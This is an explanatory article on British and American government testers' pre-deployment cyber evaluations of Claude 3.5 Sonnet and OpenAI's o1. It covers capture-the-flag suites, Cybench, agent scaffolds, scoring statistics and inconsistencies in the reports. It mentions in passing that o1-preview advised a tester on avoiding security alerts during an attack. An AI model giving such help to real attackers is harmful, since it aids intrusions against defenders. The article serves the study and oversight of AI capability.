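# What UK and US Government Testers Reported About Cyber Capability From One AI Model to the Next

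## The institutes and how they measure cyber capability

The AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their tests include hacking ability, meaning whether a model with ordinary computer tools can find a weakness in a system and use it to break in. They often test a model before the company releases it, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Both have published some of their results since 2024. They usually run older or rival models on the same tasks, so the results are a partial record of how quickly hacking ability has grown.

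### The two institutes

The UK government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). By February 2024 it had begun testing models before deployment, according to the progress reports listed on its blog. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access.

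The institutes got access to unreleased models through agreements with the developers. US AISI announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) interpreted this change as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

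Testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to attack a server scores zero on that task regardless of its skill, so testers need a version that will try if they want to measure skill. The capability they measure may therefore exceed what an ordinary customer could get from the released product.

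In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It did not say how many had been published or how many dealt with hacking. Far fewer evaluations of cyber capability are public. CAISI and UK AISI published two joint reports in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The public evaluations since then have mostly covered open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) from Chinese developers, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Most of what CAISI knows about unreleased American models has therefore stayed inside the government and the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether the published cases are typical.

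The US government has since made less of its testing public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary testing framework but did not release the document or the metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). That same month members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP gave its budget as $10 million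 a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and in November it still had no permanent director.

UK AISI publishes more but is also selective. In the first joint report, it published its findings on hacking but withheld all its findings on biology.

### Flags, ranges and the agent loop

The basic unit of measurement is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a format used in hacking competitions. A "flag", usually a random string of characters, is hidden in a target system, and the solver must complete a series of steps to reach it. In one of UK AISI's tasks, the solver must break out of a chroot jail, a walled-off part of a Linux file system. Another requires forging a security certificate so that a server on the attacker's own machine appears to be at a safe address. A program can mark answers simply by checking whether they contain the flag.

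UK AISI's prompts were short. A typical one gave the address where the flag was located and asked whether the model could find it, without hinting at the kind of weakness involved. Some of the tasks came from a public student competition, which had records of how human contestants performed. Experts wrote the others privately, partly to lower the risk that the tasks were already in a model's training data. US AISI used a public collection of tasks called Cybench.

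UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must chain many attack steps across several machines. They resemble real intrusions more closely than self-contained CTFs do, because real intrusions tend to run across a network. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. Testers can count how many steps the agent completed, so they can report partial progress even when no model reaches the end.

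A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers surround it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it, and they call the combination an agent. The joint technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which US AISI and UK AISI published in November 2024, contains a full description of the loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the tools, and a record of every step so far and its result.
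2. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a proposed action, for example a command that lists the files on a server.
3. The scaffold turns the proposal into a command, executes it in a sealed-off virtual environment and adds the output to the record. Then the loop starts again.

An attempt continues until the agent succeeds or uses up its allowance. The agent had the tools a human would want: a Linux command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor, and Ghidra, a program that translates compiled software back into readable code. UK AISI ran its agents in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard security tools. The agent also had a tool for submitting answers. For most tasks, a submission ended the attempt, but where a real user could easily tell whether the attack had worked, the testers let the agent continue until it was right or ran out of time.

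In 2024 the allowance was a fixed number of messages, the same for every model. Testers can also set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process in one attempt. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising such caps changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field appears to advance. A change in the model, the scaffold or the budget can therefore change a cyber score.

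Before the final runs in 2024, staff tested their agents on a separate development set, reviewed the results and fixed prompts or environments that had held the model back. UK AISI still fixed a few faults after the full run, and it manually credited some flags that the agent had found but submitted in the wrong format. The institutes expected users with more time to find more ways to improve the model's performance. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Both points suggest that the models could have scored higher in 2024 if the institutes had put more time and money into the tests.

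Automatic runs don't test a person and a model working together. UK AISI partly tested this by hand. On a few tasks that the agent had failed, a tester added a hint to the prompt, or edited the agent's output when it got stuck, to find out how little help it needed.

### How hard is a task?

A success rate depends on how difficult the tasks are, so UK AISI rated each task by the skill a human would need to solve it. Its 2024 scale runs from 0 to 6.

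| Level | Label | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No cybersecurity skills |
| 1 | Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, but some technical expertise, such as a software engineer has |
| 2 | Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience |
| 3 | Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience |
| 4 | Cybersecurity expert | A veteran with deep knowledge across different areas |
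| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state | Skills at the level of such a state |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state | Skills at the level of such a state |

The 2024 tasks went no higher than level 4. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed its rating, and a researcher at the institute then adjusted the ratings for consistency. The ratings are expert judgements, and only those for the competition tasks are backed by data on human performance.

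A task can also have several ratings, because UK AISI scored it separately in each area it tests, such as finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them or operating on networks. The chroot jail task is rated apprentice level for exploitation and non-expert level for network operations. Solving apprentice-level tasks does not show that an agent could do an apprentice's job. UK AISI ruled out that reading, giving no guarantee that the tasks resemble the real work of the people named in the labels.

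### From attempts to a score

Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore run each task several times and commonly summarize the results in one of two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in ten attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts each of four tasks ten times. It solves the first task ten times, the second five times, the third once and the fourth never. Its Pass@1 is the average of 100%, 50%, 10% and 0%, which is 40%. Its Pass@10 is 75%, because it solved three of the four tasks at least once. The third task counts as 10% in Pass@1 but as fully solved in Pass@10.

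Which number is more useful depends on the attacker's situation. US AISI and UK AISI used the several-attempts measure for tasks where a user can easily check whether the agent succeeded and try again if not. This fits an attacker probing a system that does not react, but is less suitable where a failed attempt would alert the defender. Pass@10 also depends a good deal on luck when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt will solve the task at least once in about 65% of sets of ten attempts, and the task will be recorded as unsolved in the other 35%.

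The 2024 report has error bars of one standard error around each average. The testers calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. If an agent solves half the tasks in a suite, the standard error is roughly 16 percentage points with ten tasks and about 8 with forty. The 95% interval common in other fields would be about twice as wide as these error bars.

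This error mainly estimates how different the average might have been if the testers had drawn other tasks of the same kind. It largely leaves out the randomness of the runs themselves. It also doesn't cover the choices the testers made for every task at once, and a better scaffold or a larger budget could shift the whole average well outside the error bar. In the summary of *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that the smaller differences between models might lie within the margin of error. When two models attempt the same tasks, however, a hard task tends to lower both scores, so the difference between the models can be more certain than their separate error bars suggest.

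### Why testers run a second model

Testers also run the same tasks on a reference model, an earlier or rival model, because a new model's score on a private set of hacking tasks is hard for outsiders to interpret on its own. If the new model solves 40% of the tasks and a model that has been on sale for months solves 38%, the release gives attackers little that they don't already have. If the older model solves only 10%, the release may matter a good deal. In the first joint test, the reference models were the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. US AISI and UK AISI noted that the older Sonnet and GPT-4o had been publicly available for several months and so offered a point of comparison for real-world effects.

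The comparison is somewhat uneven because the institutes had tuned their agents particularly to the two Sonnet models, and prompts that suit one model may hamper another. The institutes defended this as the cautious choice. It was cautious for their purpose, since a tester worried about missing a dangerous jump would rather overstate the new model's lead than understate it, but it biases measurements of progress over time. The institutes also gave each model the same number of attempts and messages without adjusting for price, though the same budget could buy more of both with a cheaper model.

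The testers wrote that the results should not be taken to indicate whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release", and that they compared models only to aid scientific interpretation and research. Successive reports are also harder to interpret together because testers tend to pick current models as references. The standard of comparison therefore rises from one report to the next, and a series of modest gaps can add up to a very large change.

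## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024, and an upgraded model under the same name on October 22, so this section calls them the June Sonnet and the October Sonnet. The two institutes tested the October Sonnet and shared their findings with Anthropic before its release, then published them on November 19. The institutes had never before shared results from parallel testing of a model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Each institute ran its own tasks. The October Sonnet did slightly better than the June Sonnet on the British tasks and about the same on the American ones.

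The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with three reference models: the June Sonnet, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. US AISI ran all three on its hacking tasks. UK AISI's written results cover only two of them, the June Sonnet and GPT-4o.

### The British suite of 47 tasks

UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks. Fifteen came from CSAW, a competition that New York University students organize, and specialists inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately. UK AISI had listed nine skills that matter in an attack and tested six of them: finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, operating on networks, working with operating systems, planning attacks and executing attacks. It did not test social engineering, malicious code or knowledge of critical national infrastructure.

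Most of the tasks were fairly easy by professional standards. Twenty-nine were at the technical non-expert level, 14 were at the apprentice level, and four were harder. The scores are Pass@10.

On the non-expert tasks, the October Sonnet scored 90%, the June Sonnet 82% and GPT-4o 52%. On the apprentice tasks, they scored 36%, 29% and 0% respectively. The table shows the gaps between the two Sonnets as numbers of tasks.

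| Tasks | Number of tasks | October Sonnet | June Sonnet | Gap in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-expert | 29 | 90% | 82% | About 2 |
| All apprentice | 14 | 36% | 29% | 1 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities, non-expert | 17 | 82% | 59% | 4 |
| Network operations, non-expert | 18 | 72% | 61% | 2 |
| Operating systems, non-expert | 25 | 64% | 63% | About 0 |

The apprentice-level result of 36% against 29%, or five tasks against four, is the only British cyber comparison in the public summary by US AISI and UK AISI.

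The conversion is approximate because some of the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks. For example, no whole number of tasks out of 25 equals 63%. UK AISI did not explain why. Some tasks may have had more than ten attempts, in which case Pass@10 would be an estimate instead of a simple count.

The largest gap is in exploiting vulnerabilities, where the October Sonnet solved 14 of the 17 non-expert tasks and the June Sonnet solved ten. Even this is weak evidence that the upgrade improved the model. In the best case for the upgrade, the October Sonnet solved every task the June Sonnet did, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. This is also the largest of several gaps, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one gap looks large by luck.

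UK AISI named four tasks that the October Sonnet solved and both the June Sonnet and GPT-4o failed. Only one, which involved finding a vulnerability, needed apprentice-level skill. The gap in exploitation is also four tasks, though UK AISI did not say whether these were the same ones. The October Sonnet led the June Sonnet by a net of only about three tasks across the two lower levels combined, so the June Sonnet probably solved at least one task that the newer model missed.

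UK AISI found less improvement in the other skills. The two Sonnets performed similarly on the 14 non-expert tasks in finding vulnerabilities. On the apprentice tasks, the October Sonnet scored 36% and the June Sonnet 22%, but UK AISI said the difference was within the margin of error. Their apprentice scores for exploiting vulnerabilities were identical. In network operations, the October Sonnet solved 13 of the 18 non-expert tasks, the June Sonnet 11 and GPT-4o five. UK AISI called the October Sonnet the stronger model in this area, but said its improvement over the June version was again within the margin of error. The October Sonnet failed all four of the harder network tasks.

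In planning and executing attacks, the October Sonnet scored 69% and 75% on the non-expert tasks and failed all eight of the harder ones. UK AISI said the tests did not cover these skills well enough to support strong conclusions.

These skill scores also overlap, because one task can count towards several of them. All but one of the operating-system tasks also required another skill, and all the models solved the one that didn't. Solving one more task can therefore raise a model's scores in exploitation, networks and operating systems at once, so leads in several skills are not independent evidence.

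### What human help added

UK AISI had testers give the October Sonnet hints and other help on three tasks it had failed alone, because an automatic score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. A model that needs one hint could still be useful to a skilled attacker, much more so than one that fails even when given most of the answer.

The hardest of the three tasks, rated between practitioner and expert, required the agent to combine three vulnerabilities to gain administrator access. The model consistently found two of them. The core of the task was to exploit a weakness in the cryptography, and the model showed no sign of being able to do this, even with extra hints.

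The model did no better on an apprentice-level web task. It sometimes suggested the right vulnerability but could not produce a working exploit, even after testers gave it the correct strategy and a partly written program. On an apprentice-level network task, it found all the devices on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task, but could not carry it out even with a tester's help.

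So the model was better at finding weaknesses and planning than at turning a plan into a working attack. It might have saved some time for an attacker who could already write the exploit, but one who couldn't would still have been stuck on these three tasks. UK AISI did not report probing the June Sonnet in this way, so it is unknown whether the upgrade made the model a better assistant.

### Cybench and its first-solve times

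US AISI used *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions: 17 from Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from GlacierCTF and two from HKCert. Sixteen tasks are about cryptography and eight are about web security. The rest cover reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), digital forensics, exploiting software flaws and a few miscellaneous skills.

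One of the HKCert tasks has a login page that asks for a password and three one-time codes. The task's files reveal the password, and a mistake in how the server compares values lets a visitor get past the codes. The solver has to find and combine both problems to reach the flag.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They have an advantage over UK AISI's ratings because they record what people did. Without guidance, the agents in the original Cybench experiments solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, which suggests that tasks that take human experts a long time are also hard for models.

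The times are only rough measures of difficulty, though. For SekaiCTF and GlacierCTF, Zhang and colleagues took them from automatic announcements on the competitions' chat servers. For Hack The Box, they used the fastest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. They counted from the start of the competition, so a task would look harder than it was if the team had worked on something else first. The 52-minute time for the login task is an estimate based on an assumption about when the organizers released the task. US AISI warned that times may not be directly comparable between competitions, partly because team sizes differed.

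In 2024, Cybench still had many tasks that no model could solve. Zhang and colleagues intended it to stay relevant for years, but it stopped being a useful test of the strongest models in less than two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model succeeded on every attempt at the Cybench challenges Anthropic ran.

### The American results

US AISI ran each of the four models ten times on each task. An attempt failed if the agent had not submitted the flag after 100 messages, with one tool call per message. The table gives the standard error for Pass@1 and, as the basis for Pass@10, the number of tasks each model solved at least once.

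| Model | Pass@1 | Standard error | Tasks solved at least once | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October Sonnet | 26.5% | 6.6 points | 13 of 40 | 32.5% |
| June Sonnet | 25.3% | 6.4 points | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 6.5 points | 14 of 40 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 5.4 points | 12 of 40 | 30% |

The October Sonnet had the highest Pass@1 but trailed both the June Sonnet and o1-preview on Pass@10. US AISI concluded that any difference between the October Sonnet and the best reference models was smaller than measurement error.

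All four models solved the same 12 tasks at least once, and 25 tasks went unsolved in every attempt. The two Sonnets and o1-preview also solved the login task some of the time. The June Sonnet and o1-preview each solved one further task, in only one of ten attempts, and that single success accounts for each model's entire lead over the October Sonnet on Pass@10. The October Sonnet's lead over the June Sonnet on Pass@1 is also small, at 106 successes in 400 attempts against 101.

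Comparing the Sonnets task by task gives a more precise estimate. They had identical success rates on 32 of the 40 tasks. On the other eight, the October Sonnet did better on five and the June Sonnet on three. On average, the October Sonnet's success rate was 1.25 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1.5. The results are therefore compatible with no improvement, and hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about four points on tasks like these.

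The October Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o, however, is 7.5 points, a little over twice its standard error of about 3.4 by the same calculation, so it is probably not due to chance in which tasks the benchmark includes.

The length of the attempts doesn't seem to have hidden an improvement either. When US AISI counted only successes within 50 messages, the October Sonnet's success rate fell by less than 1%. A limit of 15 messages reduced every model's score significantly. The hardest task any model solved had a first-solve time of 75 minutes. The October Sonnet solved it in two of ten attempts and each of the others in one, which is too few successes to rank the models.

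### Had the models seen the tasks before?

A model may score well on a public task because a solution was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. This was a concern for CSAW, the source of UK AISI's public tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score on the 2022 CSAW finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The drop to zero suggests possible contamination, though the 2023 tasks may also have been harder.

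UK AISI checked for contamination by comparing the October Sonnet's scores on public and private tasks. It did slightly worse on the private ones. Contamination could produce that gap, but so could harder private tasks, and the check doesn't separate the two explanations. There were few tasks, the public and private sets had different mixes of skills, and the difficulty raters knew which tasks were public. A private task with a non-expert rating could be harder than a public task with the same rating.

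UK AISI called the numerical comparison highly uncertain but took it as some evidence that contamination did not explain its qualitative conclusions. That seems fair for a broad conclusion, such as that the October Sonnet could do most non-expert tasks and few apprentice ones, but the comparison is less reassuring about a gap of one or two tasks.

US AISI couldn't make this check because every Cybench task was public. All four competitions had released their tasks by March 2024, and Zhang and colleagues list April 2024 as the end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data. Training data for GPT-4o and o1-preview ended in October 2023, before 26 of the 40 tasks came out. If contamination affected the Cybench scores, it probably favoured the Sonnets. That could explain part of their lead over GPT-4o, but it would make o1-preview's equal score more impressive.

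### Agents tuned to the Sonnets

The Sonnets may also have had an advantage because US AISI and UK AISI had tuned the agents to those two models. Tuning removes avoidable mistakes made by the model under test, but another model may make different ones, such as formatting a command incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of scaffold can affect results. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each Cybench task with several scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, both models solved seven of the 40 tasks. When the models could type directly into a live terminal, Claude solved eight and GPT-4o solved four, partly because GPT-4o often left out the line break that makes a terminal execute a command. In one run, it took eight more steps to add one. A tester who had used only the live terminal would have reported that Claude solved twice as many tasks, even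 though missing line breaks caused part of the gap.

A gap between two models can also disappear. In the original Cybench experiments, which allowed a single attempt of at most 15 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks and o1-preview solved four. With US AISI's agent and 100 messages per attempt, o1-preview matched both versions of Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that scores from the two studies are not directly comparable because the conditions differed so much. Such differences are also why a model's rank in one setup may not hold in another.

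The institutes, which defended their tuning as the cautious choice, acknowledged that it could produce arbitrary differences, especially where the gaps were small.

The institutes had tuned the agents for both Sonnets, so a tie with another developer's model is more reliable evidence than a lead. The October Sonnet did no better on Cybench than o1-preview despite this tuning, so the tuning can't be hiding an advantage for the new model. The new model led GPT-4o by about 11 tasks on UK AISI's non-expert level and five on the apprentice level. Tuning alone probably can't explain a lead that large, but some of it may come from the agent. The comparison between the two Sonnets is the least affected, since both had the benefit of tuning.

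### What the upgrade changed

The tests provide little evidence that the October upgrade improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacking ability. The strongest evidence of improvement is the four-task lead in exploiting vulnerabilities at the easiest level, and the Cybench results suggest that any general gain was small. Even the small differences were not consistent. When US AISI and UK AISI reported on the same models a month later, the Sonnets had swapped places on Cybench's Pass@10, and the June Sonnet had solved three of the four British tasks that it had failed in November.

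The gap between Sonnet and GPT-4o was much larger, and it existed before the upgrade. The June Sonnet solved about 24 of UK AISI's 29 non-expert tasks and four of its 14 apprentice-level tasks, while GPT-4o solved 15 non-expert tasks and no apprentice-level ones. From June, an attacker could already have had nearly all the help with tasks like these that the October Sonnet later offered.

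## OpenAI's o1, December 2024

On December 5, 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes the o1 family as a move from fast, intuitive thinking to slower, more deliberate reasoning. The two institutes tested a version of o1 before its release and published their findings on December 18, a month after their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

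This time the two institutes got different results when they compared o1 with the reference models. US AISI found that o1 solved 45% of the Cybench tasks, against 35% for the best reference model. UK AISI found that o1 solved 79% of the non-expert tasks in its own suite, against 90% for the October Sonnet. In their public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the reference models in hacking, biology and software development, except that it had additional capabilities in cryptography challenges.

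The October Sonnet, the model under test in November, now served as a reference model alongside the June Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The institutes again used Cybench's 40 public tasks and the British suite of 47, so the December report also shows how older models' scores changed when the institutes measured them again.

### Faulty tool calls

The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The scaffold can't execute a command it can't parse, and on Cybench each faulty call could count toward the 100-message limit. A model with this problem may fail a task it could otherwise solve.

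Staff at both institutes adapted their agents to o1 by changing the prompts and adding simple mechanisms that helped the agents recover from errors. They first did this on a separate development set, then ran the full evaluation and found that some problems remained. They made further repairs using the development set and ran the full evaluation again. The published scores come from the second run.

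US AISI and UK AISI did not publish the scores from the first run or say how often the faults still occurred in the second, so outsiders can't tell how much the repairs raised o1's scores or how much the remaining faults lowered them. The institutes said that a version of o1 better optimized for tool use might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions. The published scores are best read as a lower estimate of what o1 could do.

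The repairs also changed the comparison with the other models. In November the institutes had tuned their agents to the two Sonnets. In December they focused on o1, and some of the changes may have suited it better than the other models. The report doesn't show whether the faults lowered o1's score more than this extra work may have raised it.

### The results on Cybench

US AISI again gave each model ten attempts at each task. The standard errors are in percentage points.

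| Model | Pass@1 | Standard error | Tasks solved at least once | Pass@10 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 34.5% | 7.1 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 8.0 |
| October Sonnet | 29.8% | 6.9 | 14 of 40 | 35% | 7.6 |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 6.5 | 14 of 40 | 35% | 7.6 |
| June Sonnet | 26.2% | 6.5 | 13 of 40 | 32.5% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 5.8 | 11 of 40 | 27.5% | 7.1 |

o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of the three in a single attempt out of ten and another in three attempts. It solved the third, called Permuted, every time, while the four reference models failed it in all 40 of their attempts. The first human team had needed 42 minutes for it. Permuted is the clearest difference between o1 and the other models in either institute's results.

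Even this result could come from contamination, because the Cybench tasks were public. UK AISI had compared the October Sonnet's scores on public and private tasks, but the December report includes no such comparison for o1.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. By that measure, the three newly solved cryptography tasks, at 36, 42 and 65 minutes, were easier than the 75-minute task from November. That was still the hardest task any model solved, and all five models failed all 16 tasks with longer times. o1 also did worse than the October Sonnet on the login page with three one-time codes, where it succeeded in one attempt, compared with six for Sonnet.

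o1 made better use of long attempts. With a small number of messages it was no more efficient than the best reference model, but it kept solving additional tasks after the others had largely levelled off. Its lead therefore depended partly on the limit of 100 messages. A tester who had stopped every attempt early would have found a smaller gap, and one who had allowed more messages might have found a larger one.

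US AISI's specialists also reviewed transcripts of what o1 and the reference models did, together with experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and infrastructure, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. The reviewers gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on what the models' strengths and limits might mean for real attacks. The review could have shown what the scores could not, such as whether an agent failed because it misunderstood the security weakness or because it garbled a command. But US AISI and UK AISI published a description of the review and none of the opinions.

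### How firm is the American lead?

The simplest test of the 10-point gap treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of 8.0² + 7.6², or about 11 points, so the gap is only 0.9 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, so by this test the lead is very weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

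This test is too pessimistic because o1 and the October Sonnet attempted the same 40 tasks. The two standard errors are large mainly because Cybench mixes easy tasks with very hard ones. But a harder selection of tasks would have lowered both scores and left much of the gap between them.

A paired test compares the models task by task. Both models solved 14 tasks and both failed 22, so those 36 don't favour either one. Only o1 solved the other four, which were the three cryptography tasks and an easier one with a first-solve time of nine minutes. A two-sided sign test, the same coin-toss reasoning as for the two Sonnets, gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, that equally good models would produce such a one-sided split. The result is suggestive, but the probability is above the 0.05 threshold that researchers commonly use.

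The success rates on each task, which Pass@10 does not measure, favor o1 somewhat more strongly. o1 had the higher rate on nine tasks, the October Sonnet had the higher rate on one, and they tied on 30. A sign test on the ten tasks without ties gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, four of o1's nine wins were by a single attempt, such as ten successes against nine.

On average, o1's success rate per task was about 5 percentage points higher than the October Sonnet's, with a paired standard error of about 3 points. One cryptography task, Permuted, accounts for nearly half of that difference. o1 was probably the better model on Cybench, but its lead might have been much smaller without that task.

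### The British results

On UK AISI's suite, the October Sonnet scored 90% on the non-expert tasks and o1 scored 79%. If this level still had 29 tasks, as it did in November, Sonnet solved 26 and o1 solved 23. UK AISI did not publish results for individual tasks, so a full paired test is impossible. In the best case for Sonnet, it solved every task o1 solved plus three more, and a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. The non-expert result is therefore weaker evidence for the October Sonnet than the Cybench result is for o1.

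o1 also scored slightly lower than the two Sonnet models on individual skills. On the non-expert network operations tasks, o1 scored 60%, the June Sonnet 65% and the October Sonnet 70%. On those that involved working with operating systems, they scored 60%, 64% and 72% respectively. UK AISI described o1 as slightly lower in both areas but within the margin of error. The two areas also share some tasks, so the lower scores are not independent evidence that o1 is weaker.

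o1 scored 79% on non-expert tasks in finding vulnerabilities and 71% in exploiting them. It solved no task in these two skills that every other model had failed. It missed one non-expert task that both Sonnets solved once in ten attempts, which is a difference that luck could easily produce. The October Sonnet also solved a practitioner-level exploitation task, a trading game, that o1 failed. In planning and executing attacks, o1 could do non-expert tasks but failed everything harder.

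On three apprentice-level operating-system tasks, o1 was more reliable than the June Sonnet. o1 and both Sonnets had the same Pass@10, but o1 succeeded in 60% of single attempts and the June Sonnet in only 13%. That difference would matter to an attacker who gets one chance, but three tasks are too few to show whether it holds more widely.

UK AISI staff had helped the October Sonnet with tasks it had failed, but UK AISI reported no such tests of o1. In extra testing of o1-preview, UK AISI found that the model could warn a user that a recommended technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. It thought o1 was likely to have a similar ability because o1 had done better than o1-preview on the automated network tasks. Capture-the-flag scores would largely not measure this kind of help, since an agent gets the same credit whether or not a defender would have noticed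 it.

Chance could account for much of the difference between o1's lead on Cybench and its deficit in UK AISI's suite, since each model's lead rests on a handful of tasks. The choice of tasks may also matter. o1's gains on Cybench came mostly from cryptography, which makes up a large part of that benchmark. UK AISI bases its suite on nine skills that don't include cryptography as a separate area, although some of the tasks involve it.

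The faulty tool calls are another possible cause. In UK AISI's other tests, o1 scored 50% on software engineering tasks, against 67% for the October Sonnet, but its 57% in general reasoning was just behind o1-preview's leading 58%, as one would expect if o1 reasons well but handles tools badly. But o1 led on Cybench, which also requires many tool calls in a row. The repairs may have worked better in the American agent than in the British one, though neither institute tested that explanation. UK AISI said that time constraints and the limits of the exercise prevented it from estimating the most that o1 could do.

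### 46% or 36% at apprentice level

The report gives two different scores for o1 on the British apprentice-level tasks. The list of findings at the start of the cyber chapter gives both o1 and the best reference model 46%. The results section gives o1 36% and the October Sonnet 46%.

The public summary on NIST's website gives 36% against 46%, as the results section does. NIST updated that page on February 4, 2025, without saying what it had changed. The technical report still contains both figures and has no correction.

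UK AISI said there were 13 tasks at this level. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36% (four would be 31% and five would be 38%). Five out of 14 would be 36%, and the level had 14 tasks in November, so someone may have calculated o1's score with the old total. Alternatively, the results section may repeat a narrower score by mistake, since its overall figures for o1, 79% and 36%, are identical to o1's scores for finding vulnerabilities alone. However, UK AISI's percentages often fail to match whole numbers of tasks, so the mismatch doesn't prove that 36% is wrong.

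The 36% figure has better support than the 46% figure because it appears in both the detailed results and the summary that NIST later revised. The October Sonnet led by one or two tasks if 36% is correct, and the models tied if 46% is correct, so neither figure would show a clear difference between them.

### The same models a month later

The four reference models had all been tested on Cybench in November. Their December scores should have been nearly the same, because the tasks, the number of attempts and the message limit had not changed. The table compares the two reports.

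| Model | Pass@1, November | Pass@1, December | Tasks solved, November | Tasks solved, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October Sonnet | 26.5% | 29.8% | 13 | 14 |
| June Sonnet | 25.3% | 26.2% | 14 | 13 |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 25.8% | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 21.0% | 12 | 11 |

The October Sonnet gained the most, 3.3 points. About half of that came from Delulu, the 75-minute task, in which the solver has to exploit a flaw in a compiled program. The model solved it in two of ten attempts in November and nine of ten in December. It also gained three successes on each of two easier tasks and two on the login task, but lost one on another task. It solved one task for the first time, succeeding in only one attempt.

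Something other than chance probably contributed to the 3.3-point change in the October Sonnet's average between November and December. The tasks were the same in both months, so the only chance variation came from the randomness of the attempts. With ten attempts per task and the success rates that US AISI and UK AISI published in those months, that randomness would typically move the average by about one point between two runs. The published standard errors for this model are larger, between 6 and 7 points, because they mainly reflect the choice of tasks.

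The agent is an obvious possible explanation. Its new error-recovery mechanisms might have helped the older models too, if US AISI used them in those runs. The results on one web task fit this explanation, because all four reference models solved it more often in December. The October Sonnet went from seven successes to ten, the June Sonnet from four to ten, o1-preview from six to ten and GPT-4o from two to four. The results on Delulu fit less well. The other three models had each solved it once in November, and none did better in December.

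The October Sonnet itself may also have differed. In November the institutes tested a pre-deployment version, while in December they listed the version released on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. They did not say whether the two versions differed.

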